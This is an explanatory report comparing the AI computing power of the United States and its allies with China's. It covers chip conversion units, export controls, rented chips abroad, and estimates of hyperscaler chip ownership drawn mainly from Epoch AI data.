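# Comparing AI computing power held by the United States and its allies with that available to China

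## What is being compared

AI computing power is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for these calculations. To compare the United States and its allies with China, analysts count these chips, weight each type by its speed and decide which side each chip belongs to. The last step is difficult because Chinese companies rent foreign-owned chips located outside China. Analysts who agree on all the facts about the chips can still publish different ratios, depending on which side they assign the rented ones to.

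### Chips and data centers

Most of the work inside an AI model is matrix multiplication, in which a processor multiplies long rows of numbers by long columns and adds up the products. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with lighter operations in between. A general-purpose processor (CPU) does this arithmetic slowly because it is designed for long, varied lists of instructions. An accelerator uses much of its area for small units that multiply and add at the same time. Peake reports that Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU.

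The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD design. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium instead use a grid in which each multiplier passes its result to its neighbor. Huawei's Ascend is the largest Chinese family of accelerators. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, covers these five designers, who together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the work on this subject relies on Epoch AI's estimates.

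No single chip can train a leading model. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server, often eight, and data-center operators stack the servers in racks and connect them with fast network links so that many thousands of chips can share one job. The building also has to supply power and cooling, and a whole site draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates them with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. One such supercomputer would then hold the equivalent of between a quarter and half a million of those chips.

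### From designer to user

Nvidia does not manufacture the chips it sells. Its H200, which figures in much of the recent dispute over exports, is made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker or "foundry", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The foundry prints the processor onto a disc of silicon, the logic wafer. A packaging step then joins the processor with high-bandwidth memory to make a working part. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks all three inputs (logic wafers, memory and packaging) because a shortage of any one limits how many finished chips the industry can deliver. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so researchers can use customs records to trace where the chips go from there.

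A chip goes from Taiwan to a server maker, then to the company that owns it, and finally into service for its users. Each hand-over takes time, so the date a chip enters a count depends on which hand-over the analyst observes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an online explorer that divides the world's chips among companies, starts mainly from the revenue that chip vendors report. A vendor books that revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The server maker still has to build and ship the server, and installation can take weeks or months more. Such a count therefore includes some chips that have not yet been switched on, but excludes vendors' unsold stock.

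Under American licensing terms of January 2026, H200 chips bound for China pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample before export. In November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips were already in China, although no mainland company could use them.

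### Owners and renters

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI chips. The industry calls them hyperscalers, after the size of their data centers. They use their chips in roughly three ways: renting them out as cloud computing (except Meta, which has no cloud division), supplying their own AI laboratories, and running AI inside existing products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements a person sees. Epoch AI could not rank these uses by their share of the chips.

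A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best-known American example. Some of the largest technology companies also rent chips from others. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds and lets its own customers use the capacity. There can therefore be two or more contracts between the company that owns a chip and the company whose model runs on it.

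Most developers of leading models rent their computing power. As of early 2026, OpenAI got its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only large company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used. Developers rent partly because chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) observes that they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, not including buildings and power lines. Renting spreads the cost over years and lets developers use sites that cloud companies have already built. Developers may come to own more of their hardware, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 and OpenAI has reportedly shown interest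 in owning hardware too.

Chinese developers have a further reason to rent. American law restricts which chips may enter China, but Chinese companies have been able to use restricted chips in other countries through cloud contracts.

### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes the controls' purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for leading AI models, both military and civilian. The following decisions did the most to shape China's stock of chips.

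| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS adds more chips and more countries, and from November 17 applies the requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits |
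| July 2025 | Washington reverses course and tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump says that he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces its presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a license for chips that will serve data centers renting significant computing power to Chinese companies |

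The October 2023 package kept the previous year's China-wide requirement and added to it, according to the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The table omits the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set licensing tiers for the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Between those dates, exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement based on headquarters still did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

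In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review only to buyers located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to buy an H200 for a data center in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. This gave it a strong incentive to rent a chip that someone else owned there, which affects the count of computing power available to China.

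The Chinese government has also limited the country's stock of chips. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason.

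### One chip, three answers

An American company could own a chip in a Malaysian data center while a Chinese company rents it to train a model.

- **Count by location** assigns the chip to Malaysia, where it physically stands.
- **Count by owner** assigns it to the United States, the home country of the company that owns it.
- **Count by user** assigns it to China, the home country of the company that runs its work on it.

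The three rules can assign the same chips to different countries. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Its chips in Malaysia count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. None of the rules assigns them to the United States, although an American company designed them. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips into China, and any that reached China would count as Chinese by location too.

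The three rules are useful for different questions. Location affects which government could inspect a data center or cut off its electricity, ownership affects who can choose the next tenant, and use shows whose models are being trained. American law has added criteria in much the same order. The 2022 controls depended on where a chip was going, those of 2023 added the location of the buyer's headquarters, and the rule of November 2026 added the customer using the chips through a cloud contract.

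None of this establishes that a government controls the chips counted on its side. Liu and Turobov (2026) faced the same problem in mapping the wider AI supply chain for *AI supply chain country report*. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain but found only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam had one position through its companies and four on its territory. They caution that neither kind of link shows government control by itself. An American hyperscaler with a data center abroad has to answer to two governments and has its own commercial aims.

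### Which countries count as allies

"The United States and its allies" does not refer to a fixed group of countries in this field. The working list of allies is the members of NATO and the European Union, plus Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS once drew up a similar list of close partners for chip exports, reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, which included Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western and northern Europe. BIS still wanted some buyers in those countries to certify that they would not pass chips on, or provide cloud access to them, outside the group.

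The Gulf states appear separately. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are U.S. partners and want large AI data centers, but BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going there. Whether to count their computing power on the American side is a political judgment that should not be hidden in a total. Southeast Asia is also left off the list, although Thailand and the Philippines have defense treaties with the United States. In November 2026, BIS named Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as places with a higher than normal risk of diversion, and much of the difficulty over rented chips arises in Southeast Asia.

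No public source gives a total for exactly the United States and its allies. Epoch AI's ownership data has a category for Chinese companies and another for the many owners it cannot break down, so a German owner and an Emirati one may be grouped together. Many published figures therefore compare China with the United States alone, or with the whole world outside China. In a count by location, the choice of which countries to include as allies has a limited effect on the ratio. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves some 18 percent for everyone else. The ratio would be about 7 to 1 if none of that remainder were allied, and about 9 to 1 if all of it were.

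### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI produces most of the figures that other people quote. It publishes its data and methods and says its work is for researchers, policymakers and the public. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, and OpenAI, which commissioned a mathematics benchmark from it. Its sources are probably a greater limitation than its funding. Epoch relies on company disclosures, press reports and the publicly available part of commercial analysts' research. Firms such as SemiAnalysis sell their detailed counts to clients, and outsiders cannot check them.

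Agreement between sources can be misleading because many of them use Epoch's data. The Federal Reserve (2026) used that data to chart national computing capacity, so a matching figure from it is not independent confirmation. It also warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds. Press reports introduce further errors. For example, 何 wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington.

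Nvidia supplies much of the underlying sales data and has the most obvious financial interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China helps the United States. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) also includes the views of his critics. Estimates of Chinese capacity directly affect this debate. A high estimate of Huawei's output supports the argument that export controls achieve little, while a high estimate of smuggled or rented chips supports the argument for tightening them.

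The US government also has a stake in the count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its job is both to promote American technology abroad and to keep it from adversaries. The same announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Commerce officials' estimates of how many chips have leaked to China are also a measure of their own enforcement.

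## Choose a unit and a date

Nvidia's B300 does about fifteen times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, so a count of chips means little. Analysts usually convert every chip into H100-equivalents. This is a sensible default, but it measures only arithmetic, and the H20 is much better at moving data than at arithmetic. The date matters as much as the unit because the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

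### Converting chips into equivalents

One Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The H100-equivalent (H100e) uses that speed as its yardstick:

H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The number of bits is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers allow more multiplications per second but carry more rounding error. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the major laboratories now widely use that length to train and run models. "Dense" means that the speed doesn't rely on a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Vendors often advertise the speed with the shortcut, which is usually twice as high, so copying the wrong line of a data sheet can double the estimate of a fleet's computing power.

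B300-equivalents (B300e) use the same formula, with the B300's 4,500 trillion operations as the divisor. One B300 is therefore 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27 H100e, and a million H100e is about 440,000 B300e. Nvidia rates the same chip at 5,000 trillion operations in its large rack systems, which raises the conversion factor to 2.53, so a B300e figure given without its factor is uncertain by about 10 percent.

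BIS uses a third unit, total processing performance (TPP), to decide which chips need a license. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 runs at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits it runs at half the speed, 989 trillion, so the product is almost the same. The same is true of most chips, so dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 usually gives its H100e.

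| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | B300e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 640 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 5,120 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,560–1,600 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.35–0.36 | 12,480–12,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 36,000 at 8 bits, 54,000 at 4 bits |
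| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 | 1.0 | about 37,000 |

A company with 100,000 H20s and 10,000 B300s has 15,000 + 22,700 = 37,700 H100 equivalents (H100e), most of which come from the B300s.

The Huawei rows are less certain than the Nvidia ones. Epoch AI found published 16-bit speeds for the 910B from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, most often 320. The chip's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, so one 910B could be 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. The 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so Epoch assumes that it is also double the 16-bit speed.

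Chips with no 8-bit mode need a conversion rule, and the choice of rule can change the result by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses their 16-bit speed instead. Dividing the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 would give 0.40 H100e. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's production divides it by the H100's 16-bit speed and gets about 0.8, which is the fairer comparison.

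Newer chips cause the opposite problem. The B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at 13,500 trillion operations per second, which raises its TPP from 2.3 to 3.4 times the H100's. The extra speed is useful only if developers can use such short numbers without spoiling the model. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis of export policy by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, drew on industry contacts who knew of no company using it for training at the time. The think tank forecast that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 would be 21 to 1 using 8-bit speeds, or 49 to 1 using 4-bit speeds for the chips that have them. An earlier version of the forecast, measured in TPP, gave 31 to 1.

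### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia designed the H20 when American export limits on chips for China applied mainly to arithmetic speed. The company cut that speed to 15 percent of the H100's but kept the fast memory. The H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between its memory and its processor, is about 4 terabytes per second, compared with roughly 3.4 for the H100. A million H20s therefore equal about 1.2 million H100s in memory bandwidth but 150,000 in arithmetic speed.

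Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many operations a task performs on each byte it fetches from memory. At 50 operations per byte, the H100's memory can supply enough data for 3.4 × 50 = 170 trillion operations per second, and the H20's enough for 200 trillion. Both processors can handle that, so the H20 is faster. At 1,000 operations per byte, either chip's memory could supply enough data for more than 3,000 trillion operations per second, so the processors set the limit, at 1,979 trillion for the H100 and 296 trillion for the H20. The two chips are equally fast at just under 90 operations per byte.

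Training a model usually favors the H100, and so does reading a user's prompt, because the chip can process many words of it together. When writing the answer, however, a language model produces one word or fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for each one. The chip can share each fetch among several users' requests, which raises the operations per byte, but the Institute for Progress finds that memory bandwidth usually still limits this stage. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but a respectable one for answering questions.

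The H20's price also suggests that it is worth more than its arithmetic alone would indicate. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 put an H20 at about $12,000 and an H100 or H200 at about $28,000, so buyers were paying a bit over 40 percent of the price for 15 percent of the arithmetic. Some of that difference may be because Chinese buyers had few alternatives.

The choice of unit also affects national comparisons. Pilz and Khan, in a comparison from December 2026, put the lead of the top five US developers at about 10 to 1 by throughput (arithmetic) and 6.2 to 1 by bandwidth, which means the Chinese side has about 1.6 times as much bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. The B300 and 910C are too similar to explain this gap, with 3.5 and about 4 terabytes per second for each H100e. An H20 has 27, so a small share of H20s could produce it. If H20s supplied 9 percent of a fleet's arithmetic and B300s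 the rest, the fleet would have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per H100e as an all-B300 fleet.

A chip's age has a milder effect in the same direction, because designers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth from one generation to the next. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce in 2026 using only Chinese-made memory. Nvidia's output was nearly 200 times larger measured by arithmetic speed and 71 times larger measured by memory bandwidth.

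However, the ratios of 6.2 to 1 and 10 to 1 should not be read as the ratios for running and training models, respectively. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index for inference, or running a finished model, that adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Bandwidth alone would have suggested slower growth than arithmetic. The index probably grew faster because the newest systems have much better links between chips. American companies own most of those systems, so a fuller measure of inference might show a larger American lead than arithmetic does, even though bandwidth shows a smaller one.

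### Memory size, links and software

The H100 and the H200 each count as one H100e because they have the same processor. The count doesn't reflect memory, and the H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80. Some models nearly fill the H100's memory, so it can serve fewer people at once than the H200. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs language models up to twice as fast as the H100.

Links between chips matter because large models run on many chips at once. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that mainstream AI software supports Huawei's network less well than Nvidia's. Joining more chips partly compensates for weaker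 ones, but it requires more communication and adds more parts that can fail.

Different measures of the same chip can diverge widely. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold gain in inference for its GB200 system over the H200, although the newer chip is only 2.5 H100e. According to the Institute for Progress, a factor of two comes from comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200 with 8-bit on the H200. Better links between chips account for up to a factor of six, and they help most when a very large model has to answer very fast. After also adjusting for price, the institute finds the two chips roughly equal for most inference.

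Software can matter as much as hardware. On the same Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. This 4.8-fold difference is larger than the difference in 8-bit speed between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950.

### How much the Ascend delivers

Few public tests measure how Huawei's chips perform in practice, and the most often quoted figure is second-hand. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found the 910C to perform 60 percent as well as an H100. Another passage in the article gives the H200 as the comparison instead. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so the discrepancy matters only if memory limited performance in the test.

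On paper, the 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. A result of 60 percent means it delivered three-quarters of what its specifications imply relative to the H100, which also falls short of its own peak in real work. A hundred thousand 910Cs would then count as 60,000 H100e instead of 80,000. This is a reasonable rough correction for Huawei chips, but it rests on one laboratory's result for one chip. It does not apply to all of China's computing power, much of which is Nvidia hardware.

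Training seems harder for the Ascend than a 60 percent score suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The chips' H100e rating therefore overstated their value for that job. The Institute for Progress also describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. These problems may ease, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and have a strong incentive to help Huawei fix its software. A discount measured on the 910C could therefore soon be out of date.

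### Chips, dollars and watts

A server with eight H200s has the same number of chips as one with eight B300s, but the two differ in most other respects. The figures below come from the Institute for Progress.

| Measure | Eight H200s | Eight B300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 10.2 kW | 15.1 kW | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 1.7 |
| Median rental price | $22.58 | $41.24 | 1.8 |
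| 8-bit operations per second | 16 quadrillion | 36 quadrillion | 2.3 |
| Operations per second in the shortest format | 16 quadrillion (8-bit) | 108 quadrillion (4-bit) | 6.8 |

Chip counts are useful for customs records, smuggling cases and factory output, where officials and companies count individual chips. Even then, "chip" can mean either a whole package or one piece of silicon inside it. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so customers had received three million packages.

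Dollars are useful for tracking investment, and they let an analyst start from audited accounts. But they are a misleading measure of capacity because prices include the seller's profit. Google pays its supplier about $12,000 for a TPUv7, by Epoch AI's estimate, while an Nvidia B300 with nearly the same 8-bit speed costs around $38,000 to $49,000. A billion dollars therefore buys Google more than three times as much 8-bit computing power as it buys an Nvidia customer.

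Watts are a useful measure because outsiders can sometimes observe them through power contracts or cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power demand of all the chips it tracked at over 10 gigawatts, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. Converting watts to operations requires knowing which chips are in use. On the table's figures, 100 megawatts of server power would run about 78,000 H100e of H200s or 120,000 H100e of B300s. Operations per second remain the best of these measures for comparing what two sides can compute, and the others are mainly useful for estimating or checking them.

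### Stock, flow and the age of an estimate

A ratio can compare the installed stock, meaning all the chips in place on a given day, or the flow, meaning the chips added over a year. Suppose one side has 10 million H100e and adds 20 million over the next year, while the other has 1 million and adds 1 million. The ratio of additions is 20 to 1, and the ratio of stocks at the end of the year is 30 to 2, or 15 to 1. The Institute for Progress's forecast of between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1 is for a flow and leaves out imports into China. The ratio of about 7 to 1 derived from Bogaart and colleagues' figures does not contradict that forecast, because it covers chips delivered since 2022, including the ones China imported.

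Estimates go out of date quickly because AI computing power is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed that year as in 2024. If growth is steady, a stock that triples in a year grows by 32% in three months and 73% in six.

If both sides grow equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same, so an old estimate of it still holds as long as both figures are from the same date. But an analyst who takes the two figures from different sources can end up comparing different dates, which distorts the ratio. Suppose the first side had 10 million H100e in January and the second had 1 million, and by July they have 17.3 million and 1.73 million. The ratio is 10 to 1 in both months. Comparing the first side's January figure with the second's July figure gives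 5.8 to 1, and reversing the dates gives 17 to 1. This six-month mismatch changes the ratio by more than the choice between arithmetic and bandwidth does.

Growth has since been a little slower than tripling each year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that pace, the January figure in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) would still be too low by a factor of about 2.3 in December.

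Estimates also change when new information comes out. In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch corrected its number. However, "landed" could mean delivered or running, and Amazon's figure described early February, not the end of December.

### When a chip starts to count

A chip does its first useful work several months after production starts, and each source counts it at a different point. In its model of Huawei, Epoch assumes five months from the start of the memory wafer to the finished chip. Sales are recorded later, but often before the chip is running. With the stock tripling every year, a three-month delay between sale and use would mean that only 76 percent of the chips sold so far were in use.

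Delays change the ratio only when they differ between the two sides. The H200s that sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval were sales for Nvidia, but Chinese laboratories could not use them. Unsold inventory also distorts the ratio when one side's figure counts production and the other's counts sales. The Chinese designer Cambricon produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so counting production instead of sales would raise its total by about 9 percent.

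Differences between fiscal and calendar years add a smaller error. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, and that of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, ends around the start of November. Epoch AI converts their figures to calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each reporting period. When sales are rising, this dates some chips too early.

Epoch does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, though it considers three to six years a likely lifespan. The omission is minor for a stock that triples every year, because chips more than three years old make up only about 4 percent (1/27) of it, but they make up an eighth of a stock that doubles every year. If China's stock has grown more slowly than America's, ignoring retirements slightly overstates China's stock relative to America's, and more so if Ascend chips fail more often.

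## Count the world's AI chips and the share American companies own

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e), and American companies owned at least 78 percent of it. The five American hyperscalers alone held 71 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent, leaving out smuggled and rented chips. Few companies disclose how many chips they own, so these shares are estimates that start from chip vendors' revenue. The world total had probably passed 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

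### From revenue to chips

Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing hardware in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from $38.9 billion the year before. It doesn't consistently break sales down by model, so Epoch AI estimates each model's share of the revenue from remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold.

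The estimated number of chips depends a good deal on the assumed price. Epoch's sales database lists an H100 at $25,000, while its price estimate for 2024 is about $28,000. Revenue of $10 billion means 400,000 chips at the lower price and 357,000 at the higher one. Nvidia has disclosed how many chips of its two main recent generations it shipped, which is largely why the Nvidia count is the most reliable part of the dataset. When Epoch AI (2026) fixed a coding error that had set prices too high, its count of H100s and H200s rose above Nvidia's own figure. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the count ended up almost where it had started.

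Converting chips to H100e can change a chip type's share of the total. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI lists about 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000, and about 274,000 H20s. At 0.15 H100e each, the H20s come to 41,000 H100e. They made up 26 percent of the Nvidia chips sold that quarter but 5 percent of the computing power.

Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google designs them for itself and buys them through Broadcom. The estimate depends on Broadcom's profit margin, which Epoch AI assumes was 50 to 65 percent in recent years, and on how soon each new generation replaced the last. In January 2026, Epoch AI moved its assumed dates for the newer generations earlier, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their total computing power by 36 percent.

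Amazon's Trainium has the least certain count of the large American chip families. A note in the January 2026 version of the database said with relative confidence that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. After a disclosure from Amazon, the count was cut by 1.1 million chips. At 0.67 H100e per chip, that removed about 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4 percent of the world total.

The dataset leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. This undercount is probably growing. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive said shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were increasing. The dataset also omits smaller Chinese chip designers, so the overall effect on the ratio between the two sides is unclear.

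### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and has many customers, so most of the work of identifying chip owners involves its chips. That work starts with Nvidia's statements about its largest buyers. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of data-center revenue. A year earlier, it said about half came from large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the earlier share to about 60 percent. The two statements cover different groups, so comparing them directly hides a fall of several percentage points.

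Financial analysts estimate how Nvidia's sales are divided among its customers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. About 88 percent of that revenue came from data centers in 2024, so Microsoft's share of the data-center business was 19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21 percent. The research firm Omdia's unit estimates were similar, with Microsoft buying 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta buying 224,000.

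Epoch AI then checked the shares against capital spending. The analysts estimated that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during a boom in AI construction, which seems unlikely. Epoch therefore raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13 percent. The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about how much of Meta's capital spending should go to chips, because Meta doesn't report that figure.

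Large buyers also pay less. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller clouds do, so a dollar of their spending buys more chips than the average dollar. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 7.5 percent, this comes to 0.9625 ÷ 0.925, or 1.04.

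Nvidia accounted for about 12.5 million of the 20 million H100e, and about 400,000 of that went to Chinese customers through official channels. Multiplying the remaining 12.1 million by 0.21 and 1.04 gives an estimate of 2.6 million H100e for Microsoft at the end of 2025. This applies Microsoft's 2025 share to chips from earlier years as well, which adds little error because about two-thirds of the stock was sold in 2025.

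The same calculation works for the other four. In the table, the ranges for Nvidia chips reflect only the disagreement over each company's share. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Amazon's or Google's share is as low as 5 percent or as high as 15 percent, so the ranges for those two companies are outer limits.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2025 | Nvidia chips (million H100e) | Own chips (million H100e) | Total (million H100e) | Range |
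|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9% | 1.1 | almost 4 | about 5 | 3.7–6.4 |
| Microsoft | 21% | 2.6 | not counted | 2.6 | 2.3–2.6 |
| Amazon | 9% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7–3.0 |
| Meta | 13% | 1.6 | not counted | 1.6 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Oracle | 7–8% | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |

Google's total matches Epoch AI's published figure of roughly 5 million, which is a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Its TPUs account for 3.1 to 4.5 million of that. Google ranks first, but a ranking based only on Nvidia sales would place it below Microsoft, which buys more than twice as many Nvidia chips.

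The five totals add up to a little over 12 million, less than the 14.2 million that a 71 percent share of 20 million would be. Much of the difference is probably AMD chips, which the table omits. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30 percent, so the table understates those two companies the most. The combined share is more certain than any single company's because Nvidia's statements limit the plausible range for the group as a whole. That share has risen since early 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 63 percent.

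### CoreWeave and xAI

CoreWeave publishes enough data for a more direct count. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. That is about what an H100 needs, including its share of the server and network. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, so Epoch AI divided the new capacity by the power needs of the chips Nvidia was then selling. The result was 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or 852,000 including chips waiting for power.

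CoreWeave's revenue provides a good check on this figure. At typical rental prices and 80 percent use, the estimated chips would have earned the company $4.93 billion in 2025, and its actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Estimates for the hyperscalers can't be checked as closely, because their AI revenue is mixed with revenue from everything else they sell.

The count for xAI, now part of SpaceX, comes from its two large data centers near Memphis, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This count is probably a little low, since xAI may have owned chips that were not yet running. CoreWeave and xAI together held about 7 percent of the world total. Adding that to the hyperscalers' 71 percent gives the minimum American share of 78 percent.

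### What the ranges cover

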